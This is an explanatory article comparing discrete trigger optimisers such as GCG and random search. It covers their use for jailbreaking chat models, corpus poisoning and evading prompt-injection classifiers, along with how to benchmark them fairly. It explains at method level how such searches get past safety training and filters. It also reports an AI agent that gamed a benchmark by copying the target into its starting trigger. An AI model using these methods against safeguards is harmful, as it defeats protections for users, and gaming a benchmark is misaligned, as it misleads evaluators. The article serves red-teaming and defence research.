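# How to Compare Discrete Text-Trigger Optimisers Across Jailbreaks, Embedding Models and Classifiers

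## What a trigger optimiser does

Discrete text-trigger optimisation is an automated search for a *trigger*, a short piece of text that pushes a model towards a chosen output when it appears in the model's input. The search algorithm, or *discrete optimiser*, changes the trigger's *tokens*, which are the words and word fragments into which a language model splits its input. The resulting triggers are usually gibberish to a human reader, because most searches score them only by their effect on the model.

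Most published work uses triggers as attacks. A trigger appended to a harmful request can cause a *jailbreak*, in which a chat model answers a request that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. Embedding models turn texts into vectors so that a search system can match passages to queries. Adding a trigger to a planted passage can lift it into the top results, an attack known as corpus poisoning. A trigger can also flip a text classifier's label, for instance from "prompt injection" to "benign" in a filter that screens messages for smuggled instructions. Researchers also use the same algorithms to audit what a model has memorised, and *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses one to find tokens that strengthen a safety instruction.

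Researchers in these areas have mostly kept separate code and favoured different methods. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents an open-source toolbox of 17 optimisers with a shared interface, argues that the underlying algorithmic problem is the same in every area.

### The search problem

Ben-Tov and Sharif write that problem as

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big)$$

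Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the target model and $\oplus$ joins text. Each of the $N$ inputs has a prefix $p_i$ before the trigger, a suffix $s_i$ after it (either may be empty) and a target $y_i$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model's output gets closer to the target. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of permitted triggers, for example all strings of 20 tokens without special characters. In a typical jailbreak, the prefix is the system prompt plus the harmful request, the suffix is the formatting that opens the model's turn, and the target is the start of a compliant answer.

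With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a trigger of 20 there are $10^{100}$ possible triggers, so exhaustive search is out of the question.

When $N = 1$, the search fits a trigger to a single input. With a larger $N$, the aim is *universality*, meaning how well one trigger works on inputs not used to optimise it. More generally, data are *held-out* if nobody used them to develop, tune or optimise the method under test. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with one harmful request and adds the next only once the current trigger succeeds on all the requests already in the set.

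A complete attack needs a target model, a loss, an optimiser, and input templates with their targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the combination a *recipe*. The optimiser is only one part of the recipe, but papers often report the whole recipe's success under the optimiser's name.

### Why the gradient does not lead straight to a token

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A trigger cannot be changed in tiny steps because each of its tokens is an entry in a numbered list, and there is nothing between entry 4,817 and entry 4,818. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes this obstacle in terms of gradients, which cannot pass back through the selection of a token index.

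There is a partial way round. A token can be written as a *one-hot vector*, which has one slot per vocabulary entry, a 1 in the slot of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers on which the network actually computes. That multiplication is smooth, so the gradient with respect to each slot exists even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real text. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at trigger position $j$, and $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, then the gradient for slot $v$ is $G_{j,v} = g_j \cdot E_v$. Replacing the current token $c$ by $v$ should then change the loss by about

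$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx G_{j,v} - G_{j,c}$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this estimate to a character-level news classifier. One forward pass and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap, whereas measuring the swaps directly takes a forward pass for each one. For the 20-token trigger above, that would be about two million passes to make a single change.

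The estimate is rough because it uses only the first term of a Taylor expansion around the current token, and the omitted terms matter more the further away the new token's embedding lies. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared predicted and true loss changes over 640 samples and found a concordance correlation of 0.044, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. A penalty on distant tokens raised it to 0.285. The samples came from tokens the gradient had already ranked near the top, so the low correlation shows that the order within the shortlist is close to arbitrary. It does not measure how much better the shortlist is than a random selection from the vocabulary.

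### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the optimiser that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. Because the gradient can estimate the loss poorly, GCG then chooses among the candidates by their measured loss.

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot slots at every position of the trigger.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient.
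3. Draw $B$ *candidates*. Each is a copy of the current trigger with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and record the true loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new trigger, and start again.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has five tokens (ash, bell, cup, dot, elm), the trigger has two positions, and the current trigger is "ash cup" with a loss of 2.40. Let $k = 2$ and $B = 3$.

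| New trigger | Position changed | Predicted change | Shortlisted | Drawn | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bell cup | 1 | −0.9 | yes | yes | 2.55 |
| dot cup | 1 | −0.6 | yes | no | 2.25 |
| cup cup | 1 | −0.2 | no | no | 2.35 |
| elm cup | 1 | +0.4 | no | no | 2.90 |
| ash dot | 2 | −0.8 | yes | yes | 2.10 |
| ash elm | 2 | −0.5 | yes | yes | 1.85 |
| ash bell | 2 | −0.3 | no | no | 1.30 |
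| ash ash | 2 | +0.1 | no | no | 2.45 |

GCG evaluates only the three drawn candidates and moves to "ash elm". If the loss is the negative log-probability of a target response, the probability of that response rises from about 9% to about 16%. The swap predicted to lower the loss most, "bell cup", actually raised it. GCG never evaluated "ash bell", the swap that would have lowered the loss most, because the gradient ranked "bell" third at that position.

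In its original setting, GCG repeats this for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, which Li and colleagues count as 256,000 model evaluations per attack. Methods differ greatly in how much computation they use, so fair comparisons give each run a *FLOP budget*, a cap on its estimated floating-point operations. The number of steps, $B$ and $k$ are *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before the run.

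Implementations that share a name can differ in small details. The original algorithm always moves to the best candidate in the batch, even when the current trigger is better, while the version in *The Safety Operator* moves only if the loss improves. Many implementations also run a retokenisation check, which discards candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back. If someone pasted such a candidate into a chat window, the model would receive different tokens from the ones the optimiser scored.

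### Four families of optimiser

Most other optimisers are easiest to understand by how they differ in that step. The descriptions below follow the configurations Ben-Tov and Sharif ran, unless another source is named.

**Gradient-guided swaps.** Plain HotFlip makes the swap with the lowest predicted loss without measuring the actual loss, so in the toy case it would move to "bell cup" and raise the loss. The 2017 paper reduced this problem with a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. AutoPrompt measures candidates but fixes a single position in advance. If it fixed position 1 in the toy case, the best it could reach is "dot cup", with a loss of 2.25. GCG's only major change was to draw candidates from all positions, and Zou and colleagues found that this made a surprisingly large difference for the same number of candidates per step. MAC adds momentum, which blends gradients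 from earlier steps into the current one. PAL changes how GCG samples candidates and can take its gradients from a *proxy*, an open model used in place of a closed one. GASLITE averages the gradient over several samples and changes several positions in each step.

Shortlisting candidate swaps and choosing the final one are separate enough steps that either can be replaced without changing the other. For example, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's computed gradient with one predicted from an intermediate layer of the model, but still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

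**Continuous relaxation** methods optimise continuous variables and convert them to real tokens. GBDA uses gradient descent to adjust a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position. It samples with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to random sampling that lets gradients through. At the end, it draws 100 real triggers from the distributions and keeps the one with the lowest loss. PEZ optimises embeddings directly and projects them onto real tokens at every step. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms from a library of 33 existing ones, also places PGD (projected gradient descent) and ADC in this family. ADC runs gradient descent on soft token scores.

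Converting the result back to real tokens is difficult because a mixture of tokens can reach a low loss that no nearby sequence of real tokens matches. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives an idea of how much the restriction to real tokens hurts performance, using the harmless task of making a model answer in German. With 20 freely optimised soft tokens in place of a discrete suffix, and at the lower of two steering strengths, Gemma-2-2B answered 96.67% of 30 prompts in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 93.33%. The paper concludes that the discrete search was limiting its method. At double the strength, the Qwen figure fell to 70% because many outputs were empty, so an easier search does not make up for a badly set objective. Soft tokens also can't be typed into a chat window, because they are not text.

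**Gradient-free search.** Random search mutates a block of neighbouring tokens, measures the loss of each candidate and restarts after a long run without progress. QCG makes single random swaps and keeps a buffer of the 128 best triggers. RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so its shortlist is arbitrary but the rest of the step is unchanged. In the toy case, a random shortlist could contain "bell" at position 2, and the search would then find the best swap that GCG missed.

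**Beam search.** BEAST and AdvDecoding write a trigger from left to right instead of editing an existing one. At each step, they sample likely next tokens from a language model and keep the partial triggers with the lowest loss. BEAST samples from the target model, while AdvDecoding samples from a separate, smaller one. Both stop once the trigger reaches its full length, even if compute remains.

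The boundaries between families are partly convention. *Claudini* groups BEAST, a beam-search method, with discrete methods such as GCG, while Ben-Tov and Sharif group beam search with gradient-free methods. Some "GCG variants" also don't change the optimiser, including three in the survey of recent work in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026). DSN adds a term to the loss that suppresses refusals, and SlotGCG studies where in the prompt to insert the tokens, so both concern other parts of the recipe. AmpleGCG is a different kind of method that trains a separate model to generate suffixes from earlier successful ones.

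### What access each one needs

*White-box* optimisers use the target model's weights and gradients. *Black-box* optimisers work from some of its outputs. In practice there are more than two levels of access, as the requirements Ben-Tov and Sharif list show.

| Optimisers | Needed from the target model, beyond sending text and receiving its normal output |
|---|---|
| HotFlip, AutoPrompt, GCG, MAC, PAL, GASLITE | Token-level input and gradients |
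| GBDA, PEZ | Input as raw embeddings, and gradients |
| BEAST | Token-level input and the full next-token scores |
| RAL, and PAL with a proxy | Token-level input |
| Random search, QCG, AdvDecoding | Nothing more |

PGD and ADC also run gradient descent on soft tokens, so they need access to gradients. RAL counts as black-box because it uses no gradients, but it would not run against a commercial service that accepts only text.

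The loss adds its own access requirements to the optimiser's. Random search needs no special access, but if its loss is the probability of a fixed target response, the model must return the probability of every token in that response. A chat service that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities, so the attacker has to use a different loss, such as a second model's score of how harmful the reply is. An embedding service is more exposed because the loss can be computed from the vector it returns. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran random search, first published as a jailbreak method, against an embedding model that OpenAI offers only through its API.

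### Three losses for three domains

Moving an optimiser from one domain to another mostly means changing $\mathcal{L}$, the targets and the templates. The search loop stays as it is.

For jailbreaks the standard choice is the *token-forcing loss*, the cross-entropy of a fixed target response $y_1, \dots, y_m$ given everything before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid p, t, s, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

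A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the target. Zou and colleagues use a short affirmative opening that restates the request as the target, because they expect a model that has begun to comply to continue. They rejected a complete harmful answer because many different answers would do, and a fixed one ties the trigger to a single request. Forcing only the first token is too loose, because the trigger may cancel the original request and the model may then respond helpfully to something else.

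For embedding models the loss is negative cosine similarity. Let $e(\cdot)$ be the embedding of a text and $q$ the average embedding of the queries that the attacker wants to capture. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(e(p \oplus t),\, q\big)$$

where $p$ is the planted passage. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and a dense retriever ranks passages by this kind of closeness, so a passage that points in the same direction as the queries rises in the results.

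For classifiers, the optimiser minimises the cross-entropy of the class the attacker wants. For a prompt-injection filter, this loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{benign} \mid p \oplus t \oplus s)$. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead maximised the loss on the correct label, which suits an attacker who will accept any wrong label. With two classes, both objectives favour the same triggers.

An optimiser can do well on any of these losses and less well on what the attacker ultimately wants. A jailbreak succeeds only if the reply is harmful, and the usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that a stated judge or rule counts as successful. For retrieval, the corresponding measure is *appeared@10*, the share of queries for which a poisoned passage ranks among the top ten results.

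### Why defenders need strong optimisers

A successful trigger search shows that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that this optimiser, with these settings and this much compute, did not find a working trigger. A developer who tests a defence with a weak optimiser can therefore wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, reproduce specific harmful strings. PEZ and GBDA produced no exact matches, while AutoPrompt matched 25% of the strings and GCG matched 88%. Someone who had run only PEZ and GBDA, the two continuous methods, could reasonably have reported that the model resisted this kind of attack.

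Defences built from weak attacks have the same problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their classifier on adversarial examples. To save time, the attack used in training applied all its character flips at once after a single backward pass, while the attack used in testing ran a full beam search. Adversarial training cut the test attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, compared with 95.63% for training on random character changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed most of the attack's remaining success to the stronger search used in testing.

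Ben-Tov and Sharif complain that common jailbreak and defence benchmarks still rely on older optimisers, although later papers report better ones. *Claudini* goes further and argues that a defence should at least survive attack algorithms that an AI agent has automatically developed against it. Better tools also help attackers, but Ben-Tov and Sharif reply that the methods are already public and that a determined attacker can make do with a rough reconstruction, whereas defensive research depends on faithful copies. Their argument is plausible for published optimisers but less clearly so for new ones. In either case, defenders need to know which optimisers are strong, and they cannot learn this from a paper that changes the loss and the templates along with the search.

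## Holding everything fixed except the optimiser

Papers rarely introduce a new optimiser on its own. They often also change the loss, the target response, the template, the trigger's length or starting tokens, and the code, then compare the combined method with GCG as an earlier paper ran it. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that a growing number of papers report variants that improve on one another, each tested under its own conditions, so it is unclear how well the search itself performs.

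According to the adaptation notes in *Claudini*, for example, the original random-search jailbreak combined random search with an elaborate prompt template, starting triggers made for particular models, a loss on only the first response token, and a GPT-4 judge that decided when to stop. If that combination beats GCG with a plain suffix, any of the five parts could explain the difference.

Some gains also depend on how a paper measures success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes T-GCG, which adds simulated annealing (randomness that fades as the search goes on) to GCG's choice of candidates. In its preliminary results, T-GCG with a tuned annealing schedule has a higher ASR when a rule checks how the response begins, but the gain is less clear when GPT-4o judges the whole response. In *Claudini*'s controlled test, T-GCG reached a higher loss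 than plain GCG on all five models.

Papers that name the same dataset may use different prompts from it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list evaluations that ran on subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and complain that many papers document their selection poorly or not at all. A success rate on the 50 hardest prompts in a dataset is not comparable to a success rate on all of them.

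### Two controlled comparisons

Two large benchmarks address these problems by fixing one recipe and changing only the search algorithm, as far as possible.

| Setting | Jailbreak benchmark of Ben-Tov and Sharif | Random-target benchmark of *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods compared | 14 | 33 |
| Target models | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B |
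| Text besides the trigger | A harmful instruction | None |
| Target response | An affirmative response to the instruction | 10 random tokens |
| Trigger length | 20 tokens | 15 tokens |
| Permitted trigger tokens | ASCII only, no special tokens | Any |
| Loss | Token-forcing loss | Token-forcing loss, with a few exceptions |
| FLOP budget per run | $3 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{17}$ |

Ben-Tov and Sharif drew 15 instructions at random from ClearHarm, a dataset of harmful requests, and used the same 15 for every optimiser and model. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the target responses. Each optimiser ran three times per instruction with different random seeds, always from a random starting trigger. That makes 45 runs per optimiser on each model and 180 tasks in all. A run's score is the lowest loss it reached.

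*Claudini* moves further away from real attacks by drawing each target uniformly from the model's vocabulary, leaving out control tokens and sequences that do not survive conversion to text and back. It does this because an optimiser could do well on ordinary target responses just by tending to produce instruction-like text. A chat model already gives some probability to a polite affirmative opening, and a trigger that resembles an instruction to comply can raise it further. A target of ten random tokens has no meaning to exploit, so a method has to lower the loss by searching.

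Random targets are still reachable in principle. The trigger is longer than the target, so it has room for the target's tokens and a short instruction to repeat them.

This design is less realistic. *Claudini* puts no restriction on the trigger's tokens, so a user might not be able to type a low-loss trigger into a chat window. This benchmark measures how well a method searches, and the jailbreak benchmark is closer to what a red team would run.

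### Deciding what belongs to the optimiser

To run 33 methods on one recipe, *Claudini* removed most of the components designed for jailbreaks, which it identifies in nine of the methods. These components include losses that suppress refusals, rewards from a judge model, and terms that favour fluent text. For example, it removed a PGD setting that gave the first target token five times the weight of the others, because forcing that token matters mainly when the aim is to get past a refusal.

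Without this step, the benchmark would mix the quality of a search with the quality of its jailbreaking tricks. Random search is still recognisable afterwards, because how it mutates tokens does not depend on the removed parts.

REINFORCE-GCG loses more, because its central idea is to reward harmful responses directly. The original method samples several responses to a trigger, has a classifier score them for harmfulness, and uses the scores to guide the search. *Claudini* replaced the classifier with a count of how many target tokens appear in the right positions across 16 sampled responses, and chose among candidates by cross-entropy. A model will almost never produce a string of random tokens by chance, so this reward is probably close to zero for most triggers and does little to guide the search. REINFORCE-GCG finished near the bottom, but that is weak evidence about how well it works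 with its own reward. *Claudini* gives the same warning about its low-ranked methods in general.

What counts as part of the optimiser is also partly a matter of judgement. AttnGCG adds a term to the loss that increases the model's attention to the trigger. *Claudini* acknowledges that jailbreaks motivated the term but keeps it as the method's core contribution, while it removes the two-stage loss of another method, TAO. AttnGCG therefore ran with a different loss from plain GCG, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the search alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif treat a similar attention term as an optional addition to the loss and test it separately from the optimisers.

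Ben-Tov and Sharif made choices of their own that could move a method up or down:

- BEAST runs only once, which leaves most of its budget unspent. *Claudini* starts it again until the budget runs out and keeps the best result.
- QCG tries 1,024 candidates per step, down from 8,192 in the original, to save compute.
- AutoPrompt and ARCA, a method that averages gradients over 32 samples, use GCG's candidate settings, while MAC, PAL and RAL use smaller batches.
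- The listed settings mention a retokenisation check for GCG, MAC, GASLITE, PAL and RAL but not for AutoPrompt or ARCA. If the list is complete, AutoPrompt and ARCA may keep candidates that the others must discard.

These choices are all defensible, but they mean that an optimiser's place in either ranking applies only to one implementation with one set of hyperparameters, which may differ from the method its inventors described.

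The starting trigger needs a rule as well. One of *Claudini*'s AI agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, found within eight attempts that it could copy the whole 10-token target into the 15-token starting trigger. Doing so reduced the loss on unseen targets to 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.24 for the best agent-designed method without the shortcut. The researchers excluded this method from the main comparison. When they later tried it on a prompt-injection task, it did worse than the best tuned version of an existing method. Giving every method the same starting trigger would prevent this shortcut, but a method could still copy in the target at its first step, so a benchmark on random targets also has to forbid that.

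### How much the rest of the recipe matters

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran the opposite experiment, fixing the optimiser and changing the other parts of the recipe. Their base recipe used MAC against Gemma-3-12B-it and otherwise kept the settings from the jailbreak benchmark. They applied eight published enhancements one at a time, producing 45 triggers for each from 15 instructions and three seeds.

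Losses computed on different targets or with different formulas are on different scales, so they could not be used to compare these variants. Instead, each trigger was appended to 100 held-out instructions, and a fine-tuned model called StrongReject scored how harmful the responses were. A trigger's universality is its average score.

| Change to the base recipe | Universality compared with the base recipe |
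|---|---|
| Loss that stops counting target tokens once they are likely enough | Below |
| Loss that pushes target tokens above their rivals by a margin | Slightly below |
| Extra loss term for attention to the trigger | Slightly below |
| Extra loss term against the model's internal "refusal direction" | Slightly above |
| Target response taken from a copy of the model with refusals removed | Median over 1.5 times as high |
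| Loss that imitates that copy's token probabilities | Median over 1.5 times as high |
| Handwritten starting trigger | Median over twice as high, but much more variable |
| Handcrafted prompt template | Highest of all, with every trigger above 60% |

Changes to the loss alone made little difference. The target response mattered much more, and Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that the standard affirmative target is a bottleneck. A paper that pairs a new optimiser with better targets could therefore report a large improvement even if its search is no better than GCG's.

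The template result needed a control, because a good template might work without an optimised trigger. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replaced the trigger with twenty exclamation marks, which scored 2% when appended to the plain instruction and 72% inside the handcrafted template. Optimising the trigger added at most about 6 points to the 72%. The original random-search jailbreak uses the same template, so most of that attack's success on this model comes from the handcrafted template.

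The template can therefore make a comparison misleading in two ways. If one optimiser has the template and the other has a plain suffix, the first will appear far stronger regardless of how well it searches. If both have the template, they may look nearly equal because the template leaves little for either to improve.

The enhancements also interact. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the study over seven seeds, optimising each trigger on ten instructions at once. The attention term and the loss that stops counting likely tokens had both scored below the base recipe when triggers were optimised on a single instruction, but now reached about 1.5 times its median. Targets from the copy without refusals reached about 2.9 times the base recipe's median. Two of the variants that used the template scored lower than the template with exclamation marks.

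A test that changes one part at a time therefore measures the value of that part given the other parts' settings in that test. Rankings of optimisers may likewise depend on the rest of the recipe. The enhancement study covers one optimiser and one model, so it cannot show whether PAL would still beat GCG with better target responses. Finding out would require running several optimisers under each of several recipes.

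### Faults in the code

Two teams can agree on a recipe and still get different results because they implement it differently. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six plausible configurations. They judged a response at every step and counted an attack as successful if any of these responses succeeded.

| Chat template | Token filter | Numerical precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
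| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | As in nanoGCG | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Non-ASCII allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A chat template formats a conversation into the single sequence a model reads, including control tokens and often a default system message. The smaller gaps in the table may be noise, but the range from 71% to 85% among configurations with a system message is as large as many published improvements.

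In the same results, the effects of two changes are easy to confuse. Beyer and colleagues report that 8-bit weights lower ASR by 14%. That matches the gap between 85% and 71%, but those two runs also use different templates. When both runs use Meta's template and the strict filter, 8-bit weights lower ASR by 6 points.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox of twelve jailbreak methods with Tim Beyer as its contact author, identifies faults in three parts of existing code.

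**Token filtering.** Most implementations run the retokenisation check on the trigger alone. This misses merges across a boundary, where the end of the request and the start of the trigger become one token. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Across 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs, this raised the share rejected from 54.7% with nanoGCG's filter to 56.4%. The average change is small, but it affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters could not be produced from text.

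**Chat templates and whitespace.** Some chat templates distributed through Hugging Face differ from the model developer's own, and some models come with the wrong end-of-turn token. Some models also assign a high probability to a whitespace token at the start of the response. If the target omits that token, the optimiser has to make it less likely before it can make progress on the target's words. This mistake is hard to notice because many whitespace tokens disappear when the output is converted to text. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the target with real model output token by token.

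**Batched generation.** To save time, evaluation code generates responses to several prompts of different lengths together, which can change the responses even when the model always picks its most likely token. *AdversariaLLM* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's responses matched one-at-a-time generation for an average of 7.5 tokens with the standard code and 52.9 with the corrected code. For Phi-3-mini, the average fell from 54.5 tokens to 45.6. The paper also reports that the corrected code reproduced 71% of Llama's 256-token responses exactly, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 52.9 unless the two tests used different lengths. Batching can change a measured ASR but not the token-forcing loss, which is computed without generating a response.

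*AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting tokenisation raises ASR by up to 28%, and illustrates the gain with GCG on Llama-2-7B. It does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, but points seem more likely. It also describes a change from 54.7% to 56.4% as "2%", which is closer to the difference of 1.7 points than to the relative increase of 3.1%. Beyer and colleagues report that the whitespace fault lowers GCG's ASR on the same model by 28%. If both figures describe the same runs, they must be in points, because reversing a relative fall of 28% takes a relative rise of 39%. Either way, the figure is a maximum for some models, not a typical gain.

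A misplaced whitespace token makes an attack look weaker than it is, while a loose filter makes it look stronger by counting triggers that nobody could type. Putting every optimiser in one codebase avoids differences between codebases, but a fault in the shared code can still affect some optimisers more than others. For instance, a loose filter doesn't help an optimiser that already works on text.

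### Checking a re-implementation

A shared codebase can introduce errors because someone has to reimplement each method. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their version of GCG against nanoGCG, a popular standalone implementation. Both ran on Gemma-3-12B-it with the same 15 instructions and three seeds, giving 45 paired tasks, and used the same starting triggers, targets and hyperparameters.

The mean final loss was 0.597 for their version and 0.633 for nanoGCG. Their version reached the lower loss in 25 of the 45 tasks, about what chance would give, but it took less than half as long as nanoGCG.

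The test is good evidence that the two versions do not differ greatly, but it is less informative about small differences. The losses had standard deviations of 0.384 and 0.335. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the gap that extends from about 0.11 in nanoGCG's favour to 0.19 in the new version's favour. The paired differences would give a better estimate, but the paper reports only the averages and the number of wins.

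Matching nanoGCG also doesn't prove that an implementation is correct. Beyer and colleagues found that nanoGCG often fails to filter out special tokens and other impossible triggers, and a faithful copy could share that fault. For every optimiser, a benchmark needs the fidelity test and a separate check that triggers keep the same tokens when converted to text and back. Testing GCG alone isn't enough, because a faithful GCG implementation doesn't guarantee a faithful PAL or BEAST.

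### What a comparison must declare

A reader needs the following details to tell whether a reported difference comes from the search:

- **Model:** the exact version, numerical precision, chat template and system message.
- **Inputs:** the dataset, the items selected from it, the rule for selecting them, and which ones the researchers used during development.
- **Target response:** who or what wrote it, its length, and its exact tokens, including whitespace at the start.
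- **Loss:** the full formula, with any extra terms and any unequal weights on the target tokens.
- **Template:** all the text around the trigger, and the score of an unoptimised trigger in the same position.
- **Trigger:** its length, permitted tokens and starting tokens, and whether it may contain the target.
- **Validity check:** whether it covers the whole conversation or only the trigger, and whether every optimiser has to pass it.
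- **Changes to each method:** what the researchers removed, kept or replaced, with the original hyperparameters beside the ones they used.
- **Stopping rule:** the compute limit, and what happens to a method that finishes early.
- **Code:** the version, and the result of a fidelity test for each re-implemented optimiser.
- **Raw records:** the complete token sequence sent to the model at each step. *AdversariaLLM* stores these because some chat templates insert the current date, so the same script can send a different input the next day.

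## Choosing what to measure

Even with the recipe held fixed, the choice of score can change which optimiser ranks first. Papers often report a single number to answer three separate questions.

| Question | Jailbreaks | Embedding models | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the search minimise its loss? | Token-forcing loss | Negative cosine similarity | Cross-entropy of the wanted class |
| Did the attack achieve its purpose? | ASR on the instructions used in the search | appeared@10 on the queries used in the search | Share of the inputs used in the search that get the wanted label |
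| Does the trigger work on unseen inputs? | ASR on held-out instructions | appeared@10 on held-out queries | Share of held-out inputs that get the wanted label |

Loss is the obvious way to score a search because it is what the optimiser tries to reduce. It also takes little compute to measure, needs no judge, and distinguishes between two triggers that both fail. But loss matters to a red team only if lowering it tends to produce more successful attacks.

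### How well loss predicts success

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this in their jailbreak benchmark. They generated a response to every optimised prompt and scored each response's harmfulness with the fine-tuned StrongReject model. They also computed BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the response shares with the target response, and compared each optimiser's average on these two measures with its mean rank by loss.

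Spearman's correlation, which compares two orderings, was 0.90 in size between loss and judged success and 0.96 between loss and BLEU. A value of 1 would mean identical orderings. (Both figures are negative in the paper's appendix because a low rank is good and a high success score is good.)

The BLEU result is useful because the token-forcing loss is computed with the earlier target tokens already in place, so a low loss on the tenth token doesn't mean the model would have written the first nine. BLEU measures how closely the model's own output matches the target, and the judge assesses whether that output is harmful.

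For $n$ optimisers without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between optimiser $i$'s places in the two orderings. With 14 optimisers, a correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 1.8 places, and 0.96 to 1.1 places. Loss is therefore good at separating strong optimisers from weak ones, but a shift of two places can easily change the winner. The set also runs from plain HotFlip to several close relatives of GCG. Such a wide range tends to raise the correlation, and the correlation among the best few could be much lower.

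We can also infer little about individual triggers from these figures, because each of the 14 points averages 180 runs. Suppose optimiser A produces four triggers with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the one at 0.2 fails. Optimiser B's triggers have losses of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and only the one at 1.8 succeeds. A has both the lower average loss and the higher success rate, so the two measures rank the optimisers the same way. Within each optimiser, however, the trigger with the lowest loss fails and the one with the highest loss succeeds.

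One reason this can happen is that the loss sums the errors on the target tokens regardless of their position. Suppose two triggers each give a total loss of 4.0 on a ten-token target. With the first trigger, every token has a loss of 0.4, which is a probability of 67%, so a model that always picks its most likely token writes the whole target. With the second, the first token has a loss of 4.0, a probability of about 2%, and the other nine have a loss of zero. The model will probably open with a refusal and never reach those nine tokens.

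Ben-Tov and Sharif released their triggers, responses and scores, so anyone can check the relationship trigger by trigger. Comparing triggers for the same model and instruction would be most useful, since some instructions are easier than others.

### Falling loss without a jailbreak

A defence can also deliberately break the link between loss and success. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a small set of added weights to steer an optimiser's search towards 100 rare token patterns, which act as traps. The training gives triggers containing a trap a lower loss than similar triggers without one, and changes the gradient so that an optimiser like GCG shortlists the traps. Other training terms keep the loss of those triggers too high for a reliable jailbreak and teach the model to give harmless answers that are not refusals.

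In one test, they ran GCG against a defended Qwen-2.5-7B, with an attacker who knew all the traps.

| GCG steps | Mean loss | Standard deviation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0.512 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0.423 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0.367 | 0% |

Scored by loss, the longer search is 20% better, but it produced no more jailbreaks than the shorter one.

How surprising the zero ASR is depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the target's tokens. The formula in the paper sums it, and with a summed loss of 0.952 the model would give the whole target a probability of about 39%. An ASR of zero would then be a striking failure of the proxy. Many implementations average instead, in which case a typical target token has a probability of 39%, the full target is still very unlikely, and the loss had not fallen far enough. The number of prompts also matters. A companion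 test used 25, and if this one did too, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

Du and colleagues also plot losses as a fraction of their starting value. For all three models they tested, GCG's relative loss falls further on the defended version than on the undefended one, even though GCG produces far fewer jailbreaks on the defended version. Someone judging by relative loss would therefore conclude that the defence had made the attack easier. Losses are safest to compare between optimisers on the same model and target, and are much less informative between models.

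### Triggers that change when written as text

An optimiser that works on token IDs sometimes reports an accurate loss for a sequence that nobody can send as text. For example, it might put the tokens "un" and "lock" side by side. Written out, they read "unlock", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. The model then receives a shorter trigger that the optimiser never evaluated, and the loss could be quite different.

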